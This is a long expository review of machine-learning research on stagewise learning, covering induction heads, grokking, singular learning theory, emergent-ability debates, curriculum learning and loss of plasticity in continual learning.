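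A network with one layer of weights doesn't learn in steps. It follows the equation τ db/dt = s − b, where s is the strength of a pattern and b is the amount learned. Learning is fastest at the start, and every pattern reaches half its strength at about 0.69τ, however strong it is. Adding a second layer doesn't let a network of this kind compute anything new, so the steps come entirely from the way the two layers learn together.

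Between steps, the network can make mistakes that were not in its training examples. When it has separated animals from plants but not birds from fish, it partly predicts that a salmon can fly. Saxe and colleagues compare this to young children who believe that worms have bones. Animals learning a task seem to try one strategy after another, as if deliberately testing hypotheses. In *Stage-like Emergence of Task Strategies in Animals and in Neural Networks*, Boyd-Meredith, Holobetz and Saxe (2025) point out that gradient descent can produce a similar sequence of strategies in a network that does not explicitly represent them.

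As these results suggest, depth largely determines whether a network learns in stages, and the data largely determine the order of those stages. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) identifies important exceptions. If all the patterns are equally strong, a two-layer linear network goes through one plateau and then learns them together. If the initial weights are large and random, the plateaus shrink or disappear.

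In a simplified form of attention, the stages come instead from the network bringing its attention heads into use one at a time. A transformer layer has several heads, each of which searches the text separately, and a head's weights grow faster the larger they already are. The simplest equation for such growth is dv/dt = v², whose solution is v = 1/(1/v₀ − t). Suppose one head starts at 0.02 and another at 0.01. When the first reaches 1, the second is still just under 0.02. The order in which heads come into use therefore depends on their random starting weights. Adding heads narrows the gaps between those starting weights, which shortens the plateaus. Zhang and colleagues worked out these dynamics for two-layer networks, and their extension to deeper ones is partly conjecture.

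Larger networks also tend to learn simple regularities first. Language models, for example, learn early which word tends to follow which. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should study training as well as finished models, suggests another possible reason for this order. Networks may just favour patterns that occur often, and simple ones may be common in nature or in the data people collect.

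### Induction heads

Language models with more than one layer change sharply early in pretraining. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced this change to pairs of attention heads that work together. Suppose a story has mentioned the Dursleys, and "Durs" has just appeared for the second time. A head in an earlier layer has already added to each token information about the token before it. A head in a later layer, called an induction head, uses this information to find the token that followed "Durs" the first time and makes the model more likely to predict it. The later head needs the earlier head's output, so a standard transformer needs at least two layers to do this.

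The procedure works on any repeated sequence, including random tokens that have never appeared together before, so it is a simple form of in-context learning.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing a model's error on the 500th token of a text with its error on the 50th. The difference rose from less than 0.15 nats, a unit of prediction error, to roughly 0.4, meaning the model gave the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. The rise happened between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens in models of many sizes, and induction heads appeared in the same period. The learning rate and other settings had no scheduled change at that point. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

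The timing alone doesn't prove that induction heads caused the improvement, so Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture to let each head use information about the previous token when comparing tokens. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than they had without the change. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The evidence for the largest models is weaker because the researchers didn't remove heads from them and had only about 15 snapshots of each one's training.

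The change made some predictions worse. After two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", the models became more likely to predict "Dursley" after "Mrs", so they did worse when the text introduced Mrs Potter.

Later research has made the timing more predictable. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the time before an induction head appears in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context roughly quadruples the wait. An engineer who chooses a context length for other reasons may therefore also change when this stage begins.

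### Calculating the plateaus in advance

Researchers can calculate the error at which a network will pause when it learns an artificial language. In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) used a grammar with three levels of rules and eight symbols at each level. Each symbol splits into two or three symbols at the next level, so sentences have between 8 and 27 tokens. A transformer reads all but the last token and has to predict that one.

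Parley tested the networks on sentences in which every split was three-way. About 10¹⁶ such sentences are possible, far too many to memorise, and they make up only about one in 8,000 sentences in mixed training data.

If a network uses only the two tokens before the missing one, and the final split is known to be three-way, about two candidates for the last token remain and the error is ln 2, or 0.69. If the final split might also be two-way, those two tokens don't show which rule applies, and the expected error rises to ln 2 + ¾ ln 2, or 1.21. The error of transformers trained on mixed sentences first levelled off near 1.21. It dropped to about 0.69 once they could identify the group of three before the last one, then fell twice more as they used higher levels of the grammar. Parley confirmed this by training simple classifiers on the networks' hidden states. Information about each part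 of the grammar became readable at the stage that required it.

Depth also affected whether networks reached the final stage. Three layers were enough when all the training sentences had three-way splits. On mixed sentences, three-layer networks never reached the final stage, even when Parley made them wider and trained them for about 10 million steps. Parley conjectures that four layers are the minimum. Six-layer networks trained more reliably, and twelve-layer networks did no better than those with six.

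### How in-context learning appears and fades

A suitable architecture won't produce in-context learning unless the training data encourage it. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained networks on sequences of eight handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth character to identify. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the networks could memorise the labels. They then tested the networks on unfamiliar characters with randomly assigned labels, which could be identified only by using the examples in the sequence.

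Transformers passed this test when the training data had two properties. First, characters had to appear in bursts, several times in one sequence and then not again for a while, as a person's name does in news articles. Second, the data had to contain many different characters, each of them rare. Raising the number of different characters from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, did not learn in context when they had the same number of weights and were trained on the same data.

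In most of these experiments, networks that learned well from context were poor at remembering labels, and vice versa. A transformer could do both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, which is also how words are distributed in natural languages.

Chan and colleagues stopped training after about 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, ran a similar experiment for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning appeared and then faded as the network came to rely on memorised labels. This was surprising because every training sequence contained the answer, so the network could have kept copying it from the sequence. The training error kept falling, so someone watching only the error would not have noticed that in-context learning had faded.

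Adding layers didn't prevent the fading. Adding more kinds of character slowed it, and a penalty on large weights seemed to stop it.

The finding matters because the view that a model can keep learning with its weights frozen relies on in-context learning surviving until the end of training. Large language models are probably less likely to lose it. Singh and colleagues' main experiment had only 32,000 images to memorise, whereas a language model's training data keeps introducing new names and phrases. In Olsson and colleagues' models, the measure of in-context learning stayed roughly constant after its early rise.

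### Grokking

Singh and colleagues describe the fading of in-context learning as, in a sense, the opposite of grokking. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns a rule that also works on new ones.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights on division modulo 97, in which whole numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps round to 1. The researchers used half of the 9,312 possible problems for training and represented each number by an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no information about which numbers were larger.

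The network trained on half of the problems and answered nearly all of them correctly within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it improved very little until about step 100,000 and needed close to 1,000,000 steps to do equally well. This late rise took up most of the run, although it looks sudden on a logarithmic time axis.

A common explanation involves weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Once a network fits its training data, the error barely changes the weights, and weight decay gradually moves the network towards solutions with smaller weights, which often generalise better than memorised answers.

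Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, worked out the delay exactly for linear models. Some combinations of weights have no effect on the training answers, so only the decay acts on them. In the simplest case, with learning rate η and decay d, what remains after k steps is:

wₖ = (1 − ηd)ᵏ w₀ ≈ e^(−ηdk) w₀

With η = 0.001 and d = 0.1, these leftover weights take 10,000 steps to shrink by about 63%. Doubling either setting halves the time. Kim found that the delay in a modular addition task scaled as predicted.

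*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) found that weight decay had a weaker effect than Kim's formula predicts. Across 297 runs in which networks grokked, doubling the decay shortened the time to generalisation by about a third, rather than by half. Doubling the share of examples used for training had a larger effect, cutting the time to about a quarter of its original length.

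Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues' million-step run didn't use any. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, grokking can occur without it. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reviews models that generalise late even though their features never change, so late generalisation doesn't have to mean the network has discovered a new way to represent the problem.

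In Power and colleagues' experiments, the long delay between memorising and generalising typically occurred when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise. With more examples, accuracy on the training and test problems tended to rise together. For some rules, such as x³ + xy² + y, the network only memorised, even when it trained on 95% of the possible problems. So whether memorising and generalising appear as separate stages depends heavily on the rule and on how much data people provide.

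### Fit against complexity

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a more general account of stages. It treats learning as a trade between fitting the data and staying simple. With n training examples, each region of possible weights has a score, and the region with the lowest score wins:

score ≈ nL + λ ln n

L is the average error per example, and λ measures complexity. Complexity is low where many small changes to the weights leave the error unchanged.

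Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.50 and λ = 10, and a more complex one has L = 0.45 and λ = 30. With 1,000 examples, their scores are about 569 and 657, so the simple solution is preferred because its score is lower. With 10,000 examples, the scores are about 5,092 and 4,776, so the complex one is preferred. The preference switches at around 3,200 examples, because nL grows faster than ln n. The preferred solution can therefore change abruptly even though the data accumulate steadily.

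Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for such stages in a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They estimated λ throughout training and marked a boundary wherever it levelled off, which gave five stages. The model learned which tokens tend to follow which in the first stage, and common longer phrases in the second. One of the two kinds of head needed for induction formed in the third stage and the other in the fourth. Training runs that started from different random weights went through similar stages.

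Hoogland and colleagues call this preliminary evidence. The theory describes Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights, whereas gradient descent moves a single network from one setting to the next. Nobody has fully explained why a theory of Bayesian inference should predict what gradient descent does. The estimated complexity also fell in some stages, but the simple tradeoff between fit and complexity explains only increases.

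The theory has nevertheless made a prediction that experiments support. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, studied how giving one training example more weight changes a network's error on another. Near a switch between two solutions, the theory adds this term to the usual influence:

p(1 − p) × (difference in error on the first example) × (difference in error on the second)

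Here p is the probability of the old solution, and each difference is between the old solution and the new one. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.09 when p is 0.9 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is 0.5. An example's influence can therefore peak in the middle of a transition, and can also change from helpful to harmful.

Both effects appeared in a network of the kind Saxe and colleagues had analysed. At first, learning about dogs helped it learn about sparrows, since both are animals. Later, when it was learning to distinguish mammals from birds, the dog example made its predictions about sparrows worse. Lee and colleagues also found that removing an example for a short part of training had the largest effect when the example's influence was at its peak.

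They found similar changes in Pythia, a family of language models. Early in training, learning from opening brackets and similar marks helped the models predict the closing ones, and vice versa, but it soon made those predictions worse. In a small language model, giving repeated sequences extra weight sped up the formation of induction heads much more when this began as the heads were starting to form than when it began earlier. What a network gains from an example thus depends on the stage it has reached, even when nobody has deliberately ordered the data.

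### Are the jumps real?

Researchers have also reported sudden jumps in ability between smaller and larger models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In multi-digit arithmetic, for example, models scored close to zero up to a certain size, and then scores rose steeply.

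Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a completely correct answer counts, the score is p⁵:

| Accuracy on each digit | Score for the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
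| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

When a test counts only fully correct answers, steady improvement on single digits can look like a sudden gain in arithmetic ability. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the arithmetic of GPT-3 models to give credit for partly correct answers, and found that performance improved smoothly with model size. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under one of two metrics that give no partial credit. The researchers also made image networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a similarly strict metric.

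This criticism doesn't explain the stages within a training run that appear in the prediction error. Prediction error falls even when a network improves only partly, and the induction-head change is visible in the average error over many thousands of tokens. Parley's plateaus are also plateaus in prediction error. In Power and colleagues' division experiment, the error on new problems rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 and only then fell, so the scoring method didn't cause the delay.

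A smooth average can also hide sudden jumps. Olsson and colleagues note that if a language model suddenly learned arithmetic, the change would barely show in its overall error. Hundreds of small abilities could each appear suddenly at different times and still add up to a smooth curve. The best check is to rescore the task with partial credit and see whether the jump remains. Even a jump that disappears under this check can matter in practice, since a total with one wrong digit is of little use to an accountant.

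### What "unplanned" means

People may call a stage unplanned because nobody foresaw it, or because they think nothing the engineers supplied determined it. Induction heads were unplanned only in the first sense. Researchers discovered them by examining trained models, but a change to the architecture made them possible in one-layer networks. Similarly, Chan and colleagues could produce or prevent in-context learning by changing the training data. Random starting weights also have some influence, although the stages Hoogland and colleagues found were similar across runs.

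Predicting stages requires more knowledge than causing them. Parley could calculate the plateaus because the grammar was fully specified, and nobody has a comparable description of ordinary text. Developers of language models will therefore probably keep finding stages they did not foresee, even though their choices of architecture and data largely determine those stages.

This gives some support to both sides of the dispute about engineering. The stages show that a fixed learning rule can produce abilities that nobody described to the network, as Sutton's view requires. But the stages don't continue indefinitely. Parley's three-layer networks never reached the final stage, however long they trained, while deeper networks did. This suggests that the three-layer networks were close to a limit set by their design, although Parley's failure to find settings that worked for them doesn't prove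 that none exist.

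## Whether learners need a planned curriculum

A network can pass through stages that nobody planned and still need an engineer to put its lessons in a workable order. If it does, learning alone doesn't explain its development, because someone who already understands the subject has to plan the curriculum. According to *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021), almost every animal experiment starts with an easy version of the task, and training often fails entirely without this. A well-known early experiment suggested that neural networks need the same help.

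### Starting small

In *Learning and development in neural networks*, Jeffrey Elman (1993) trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language. A typical sentence was "boys who chase dogs see girls". To predict "see" rather than "sees", the network has to retain the information that the subject was "boys", although "dogs" is closer to the verb.

When the network trained on the full language from the start, it failed, even on the sentences it had trained on. Elman then introduced complex sentences gradually. The network first went through 10,000 simple sentences five times. Four more batches of the same size followed, in which 25%, 50%, 75% and finally 100% of the sentences had embedded clauses. This time the network learned the grammar and could apply it to new sentences.

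Children don't hear only simple sentences first and complicated ones later, so Elman tried a second method that left the sentences unsorted. The network's memory was its previous hidden state, which it received as an extra input with each new word. Elman wiped this memory after every three or four words at first, then after every four or five, and so on, until he stopped wiping it in the fifth phase. The first phase took 12 passes through the data instead of five, but the network ended up just as good.

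Elman attributed both results to the way gradient descent uses examples. Each example changes the weights slightly and isn't stored, so the network can't go back to earlier examples to test a new hypothesis. It also can't jump to a very different solution, because the weights move only in small steps. What the network learns early therefore restricts what it can learn later. Simple sentences already show the difference between nouns and verbs, between singular and plural, and between verbs that take an object and verbs that don't. A network that has learned these distinctions has only embedded clauses left to learn.

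The same restriction can do harm. Suppose a network has to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and the engineer at first holds back the case where both are 1. The other three cases also fit a simpler rule, "output 1 if either input is 1". Elman reported that a network that has learned the simpler rule typically can't recover when the fourth case is added. An engineer who starts small therefore has to know which omissions are harmless, which requires some understanding of the answer.

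### Why another laboratory got the opposite result

In *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language* (1997), Rohde and Plaut used a network of the same size and a very similar grammar, and found no advantage in starting small. They made six versions of the language. For each version, 20 networks trained throughout on material in which 75% of sentences were complex, while another 20 started with simple sentences and progressed to complex ones. Starting simple did not produce a lower error in any version.

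One difference from Elman's experiment was the language, since Elman let any noun go with any verb of the right type. Rohde and Plaut added restrictions based on meaning. For example, only people could walk something, and it had to be a dog. An embedded clause then contained clues about the noun it described, which helped the network keep track of that noun. The more embedded clauses followed these restrictions, the more useful it was to start with the full language. But starting with the full language also worked better in an unrestricted version very close to Elman's, so the change in language can't fully explain the different results.

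The other difference was in the training settings. After a wide search, Rohde and Plaut chose a learning rate of 0.004, where Elman had used 0.1, and starting weights up to a thousand times larger than his. They also measured error differently. When they went back to settings like Elman's, the error of networks trained on the full language rose from 0.0042 to 0.088. Poor settings were therefore probably a large part of why his network failed. But those settings don't explain why it succeeded when the sentences were sorted, because in this rerun the networks that started small did even worse, with an error of 0.107.

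Rohde and Plaut found one language in which starting small clearly helped. Every sentence contained an embedded clause that had no connection with the main clause, not even agreement in number. The network had to retain information while processing words unrelated to it, which they considered unlike real language. They argued that a recurrent network trained on ordinary sentences learns short-range patterns first anyway, so nobody needs to arrange it.

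In their fuller account, *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999), Rohde and Plaut found that Elman's second method, limited memory, was also unnecessary and became a hindrance as the language grew more like English.

A memory limit may still be useful for another reason. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) describes transformers that learn language better when they favour recent words, on roughly the scale of human working memory. The limit stays the same throughout training, so the benefit can't come from starting small and growing.

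### Sorting examples by difficulty

Yoshua Bengio and three colleagues gave curriculum learning its usual definition in 2009. Training begins with a selection of the data, usually the easier examples. The selection then becomes steadily more varied as examples are added and none are removed, until the learner is training on all the data.

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, tested the idea on a large scale with picture recognition. Their version has three parts: a score for the difficulty of each example, an order, and a pacing function that sets how many examples are in use at each step. The simplest pacing function grows in a straight line:

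g(t) = N × [b + (1 − b) × t/(aT)], until g(t) reaches N

The network starts with a fraction b of the N examples and has all of them after a fraction a of the training length T. With 50,000 pictures, b = 0.2 and a = 0.8, it starts with the 10,000 easiest, has 30,000 when training is 40% complete, and has all 50,000 at 80%.

Wu and colleagues combined 180 pacing functions with three orders of training examples (easiest first, hardest first and random), for a total of 540 schedules. A few of these would look good by luck, so they also trained 540 networks in the ordinary way and compared the best results from each group. No schedule did significantly better than ordinary training. Random order did as well as the other two, so the small differences they saw were not due to ordering the examples by difficulty.

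Training on the easiest pictures first made no difference over 17,600 steps, but it helped over 1,760 steps and helped more over 352. In the shortest runs, growing the dataset in random order also helped, so part of the gain came from repeating a small set of pictures.

Easiest-first also clearly won when Wu and colleagues gave 20% to 80% of the pictures wrong labels. Its advantage came from avoiding those labels. With 20% or 60% of the labels wrong, the best schedule in effect left out all the mislabelled pictures. A picture of a frog labelled "truck" counts as very hard, so a schedule that never reaches the hardest examples never trains on it. This is useful, but it is closer to filtering out bad data than to teaching examples in a planned order.

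Producing the scores took a lot of training, because the researchers rated each picture by how reliably other networks classified it when it was left out of their training data. An engineer who wants this kind of curriculum must therefore first train several networks without one.

### Child-sized text

Large language models are trained on far more words than any child encounters, so the order of their text might matter less than it would for a learner with little text. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, limits models to 100 million words of training text, or 10 million in its smaller version. A child hears about 10 million words in the first two to five years.

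Curricula were the most popular idea in the first competition. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that 13 of 31 teams tried one. They sorted sentences by length, word rarity, grammatical complexity or how hard they were for another model to predict, and some gradually enlarged the vocabulary. Most attempts gave no consistent improvement. One team compared many kinds of curriculum against careful baselines, found no general benefit, and won a prize for a convincing negative result. The winner of the track with the loosest rules sorted its data by difficulty, but it also made 40 recombined versions of its text, so the sorting may have contributed little.

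Entries with modified architectures did best. The overall winner also made more than 2,000 passes through the smaller dataset. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that ordering should matter least in such long training, because the network has plenty of time to learn everything. The organisers of the third competition ruled out long training as an explanation by allowing only about ten passes. Even so, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that curricula were again the most common approach and that new architectures and training objectives were again the most effective. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that similar approaches worked, as did better datasets.

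A competition is a rough test of curricula because the entries differ in many ways at once. The best evidence for curricula comes from a direct comparison in a Chinese version of the contest. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that a curriculum raised one small model's average on language-understanding tests from 59.70 to 60.99, which was enough to win that part of the competition. The 1.3-point gain is useful, but the model had learned nearly everything without the curriculum.

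A tutor that reacts to the learner might help more than a fixed order of material. The third BabyLM competition allowed a larger model to correct the small model's writing or respond to it with new text. Some entries that used this approach beat the organisers' baseline, but *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that none beat the models trained on text alone under the stricter rules.

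### Staged training in larger systems

Developers of large language models do plan the order of training, though seldom from easy to hard. Olmo 3, for example, trained first on general text and then on more specialised material. Its success doesn't show that this order was necessary, because the later phases also changed how much of each kind of text the model trained on. Testing the order would require training a second model on exactly the same text in shuffled order.

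Sequence length often grows in stages too. Charpentier and colleagues trained their baseline on sequences of 128 tokens for the first 60% of the run, then 256, then 512. This resembles Elman's growing memory, but shorter sequences also take less computation, so engineers would have a reason to start with them even if the model learned nothing extra from it.

The schedule can also change the network itself. Zhang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Staged Depth Training*, tested this on networks that solve equations from physics. Such a network takes a position and a time, outputs a quantity such as temperature, and has an error wherever its output violates the equation. Their method works as follows:

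1. Train a shallow network, for example three layers plus an output layer.
2. Discard the output layer and freeze the weights of the rest.
3. Add new layers and a new output layer on top, and train only these.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network has its full depth.
5. Unfreeze all the weights and train the whole network together.

The network trained in stages ends up with the same architecture as one trained all at once, after the same number of updates. On 20 problems with three kinds of network, the staged version had at least 5% less error in 40 of 59 comparisons and never had 5% more. The average reduction was about 30%.

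In one case the three-layer network alone had a relative error of 1.26, worse than the error of 1 from a network that outputs zero everywhere. Yet a six-layer network built on those three layers reached an error of 0.017, compared with 0.046 for ordinary training. The first stage had evidently produced useful internal features, even though its outputs were wrong.

Freezing the shallow layers seems to matter. Copying them without freezing helped somewhat, but staged training had 9% to 25% less error than copying alone in the four cases tested. Restarting the training program at the same moments without changing the depth gave no consistent benefit.

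This is the clearest case here of a planned schedule improving the results of a fixed architecture. It also shows that a network can stop improving well short of what its architecture allows. But the schedule took a lot of engineering. For each problem, a search program tried 30 combinations of settings, including the length of each stage, and the researchers reported the best. Ordinary training also had 30 trials, but all the runs used the same random seed. The method may also suit physics better than language. The error in these physics problems depends on how quickly the network's output changes from place to place, which makes it especially hard to train upper layers while the lower ones are still changing. Other researchers have added layers to transformers during training, often to save computation.

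Cascade-correlation leaves more of the timing to the learner, because it adds a neuron whenever the error stops falling.

### Letting the learner choose

A learner could select its own lessons by the same kind of rule. The rule can't be "practise whatever you are worst at", because some things can't be learned at all. A better one uses learning progress, the recent fall in prediction error:

progress = average error a while ago − average error now

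Suppose a robot predicts what it will sense after each of three activities:

| Activity | Error a while ago | Error now | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at a blank wall | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Hitting a hanging toy | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Watching random flicker | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The robot seeks learning progress, so it hits the toy until its error there levels off. Its progress is then zero, and it moves on to something else. If it sought large errors instead, it would watch the flicker forever.

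Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner tried this in their 2007 Playground experiment. They put a robot dog on a baby's play mat with several toys, including one it could bite and a hanging one it could hit. The program divided the robot's experience into regions, kept a separate predictor for each, and usually chose the action it expected to improve its predictions most. The robot first moved at random, then went through periods of repeating one kind of action in every direction, such as biting at empty air. Later it bit the biteable toy and hit the hanging one.

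The researchers had not scheduled that sequence, but they had supplied the toys, the robot's movements and sensors, and the rule for measuring progress. There were also few enough activities for the robot to try them all. A learner with millions of possible activities can't do that. It also can't distinguish an impossible activity from one it isn't ready for, because it makes no progress on either. It has to keep trying neglected activities at random in case one has become learnable.

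Some language models already adjust their own training tasks in a small way. A masked language model learns by filling in words that the training program has hidden. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* reports that one such model, which adjusted the choice of hidden words during training, came first on language tasks in the smaller track of the third BabyLM competition.

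The same 2026 paper lists other strong entries that instead combined two training objectives, so adjusting the exercises was one of several ways to do well.

### Evolving the lessons too

Choosing among lessons is no use if the right lesson isn't on the list. In 2019 Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley introduced POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, which creates new lessons as it goes. Its learners are simulated two-legged walkers, each controlled by a small neural network, and its lessons are obstacle courses. It starts with one walker on nearly flat ground and repeats three steps:

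- It copies some of the existing courses with small random changes, such as a wider gap or a taller stump. It keeps a new course only if the current walkers find it neither too easy nor too hard, and it prefers courses unlike earlier ones.
- Each walker practises on its own course.
- Walkers try out each other's courses, and a visitor that does better than the resident replaces it.

The third step can produce routes that a teacher would be unlikely to plan. In one run, a walker on flat ground had settled into shuffling on one knee. A copy moved to a course with stumps, where it had to learn to stand up. Its upright descendant then moved back to the flat course and beat the original. The walker needed practice on the harder course to improve on the easier one, whereas a curriculum sorted by difficulty would put the easier course first.

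POET produced walkers that could cross courses on which training from scratch failed. Its inventors also tried a planned curriculum that started on flat ground and moved step by step towards the obstacles of a chosen course. This curriculum could not match POET on the hardest courses. The result is good evidence against that plan, although an expert might have designed a better one.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes a related method, MAESTRO, for two-player games. It searches for pairs of opponent and game level on which the learner falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. The two have to be chosen together because the hardest opponent on average and the hardest level on average don't necessarily make the most useful pair. As training continued, MAESTRO selected driving tracks with more sharp turns and laser-tag arenas with more walls, without anyone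 scheduling the change.

People still decided what a lesson could be. POET could vary the stumps, gaps, steps and roughness of the ground, but it could not add a door or a second walker. Its inventors also fixed the walker's body, the reward for moving forward, and the limits for "too easy" and "too hard". These inputs needed no revision as the walkers improved, but they can still limit how long the growth lasts, as AdA's tasks and small network did. Language models that write their own practice problems have a much wider range of possible lessons, but something then has to check the answers.

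Learners might not need a planned curriculum for either of two reasons. The order of lessons might not matter, as in Wu and colleagues' longer runs, where shuffled data did as well as any plan. Or the order might matter, but the learner might be able to find a good one itself. Showing this would require a subject in which one copy of the learner fails when trained on shuffled data and another succeeds with a carefully planned curriculum. A third copy would choose its own lessons from the same material, using a rule fixed beforehand and the same total computation, including any used to judge difficulty. If the third copy matched the second on unfamiliar tasks, and did so in several unrelated subjects without anyone adjusting the rule, engineers would no longer need to plan the lessons.

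## Whether networks can keep learning in their weights

A learner that chose its own lessons well would still have to keep what it learned. Developers usually avoid this problem by freezing the weights before release. If training continued after release, the network would tend to fail in two ways. It could lose earlier abilities as it learned new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. After long enough, it could also become bad at learning anything new, which they call loss of plasticity.

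### How a network forgets

Take a network with only two weights:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

In task A, both inputs are 1 and the right output is 2. In task B, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right output is 3. Suppose the network has learned task A with both weights at 1, and then trains only on task B. Because x₂ is 0 in task B, changing w₂ has no effect on the error, so gradient descent raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1. The network now gets task B right, but its output for task A has risen from 2 to 4.

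With w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, the network would give the right output for both tasks. Training didn't find those weights because the error on task B contains no information about task A. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in 1989, and researchers have developed three main kinds of remedy.

Replay mixes old examples with new ones. If the network alternates between A and B, gradient descent takes it to 3 and −1. But replay requires storing the old data, and each round of training takes longer than the last. Companies often train a new network from scratch on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

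The next remedy is a penalty on changing important weights. In elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, the network trains on task B with an extra term:

total error = error on B + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of a weight after task A, Fᵢ measures how much task A depends on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, A depends equally on both weights. If the error on B is ½(w₁ − 3)² and λF is 1, w₁ stops at 2. The network then outputs 3 for task A and 2 for task B, so both answers are off by 1. The penalty works better when the tasks depend on different weights. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Consolidating Language Models* that measuring each weight's importance takes a lot of computation in a large language model.

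Engineers can also freeze the old weights and add new ones. A third weight of 2, used only in task B, would correct that task without affecting task A. Language-model developers often add adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a layer. The network grows with each task, though, and something has to determine which added weights to use.

Such methods can already be useful in narrow settings. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual learning on five years of maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. Factory machines produce too much sensor data for a company to keep it all and retrain repeatedly. Continual-learning methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as a separate model for each configuration.

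### Loss of plasticity

Training can fail even when the old tasks no longer matter. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row and tested them only on the current one.

In each task, the network had to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, and then stop signs and school buses. It made 250 training passes through 1,200 pictures and was then tested on 200 others. The tasks did not get harder, so a falling score meant the network was getting worse at learning.

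On early tasks, networks scored up to 88%. By the 2,000th task, their scores had fallen close to or below those of a linear network that learned every task from scratch. Changing the learning rate altered when the decline began but did not prevent it.

Another experiment ruled out forgetting as the cause. The researchers trained a network on five kinds of picture, then added five more at a time until there were 100, while continuing to train it on all the earlier ones. They compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same pictures. The network with earlier training was more accurate at first, but it fell behind after 40 kinds of picture, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

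The decline was worse in a simulated ant that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. The floor and the ant's body stayed the same throughout, but an agent's data depend on its own behaviour, so they can keep changing even when its environment is fixed.

Dohare and colleagues found that many of the network's artificial neurons, or units, had become dormant. In the picture experiment, this meant they were active less than 1% of the time. Other units had become too similar to each other. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its combined input is negative. If this happens for every example, the slope of the error with respect to the unit's incoming weights is also zero, so gradient descent cannot reactivate it. Weights also tended to grow during long training.

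### Continual backpropagation

Backpropagation is the standard procedure for working out the slopes that gradient descent uses. Dohare and colleagues added a step that resets units the network hardly uses. They first estimate each unit's usefulness, u, after every update:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output and the w are its outgoing weights, so a unit scores low if it is rarely active or has little influence on the next layer. The rest of the procedure is as follows:

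1. At a fixed average rate, the program picks the least useful unit in a layer.
2. It gives the unit new random incoming weights, like those it had before training.
3. It sets the outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit does not disturb what the network has learned.
4. It protects the unit from another reset for a set number of updates, because a unit with no outgoing weights has a usefulness of zero.

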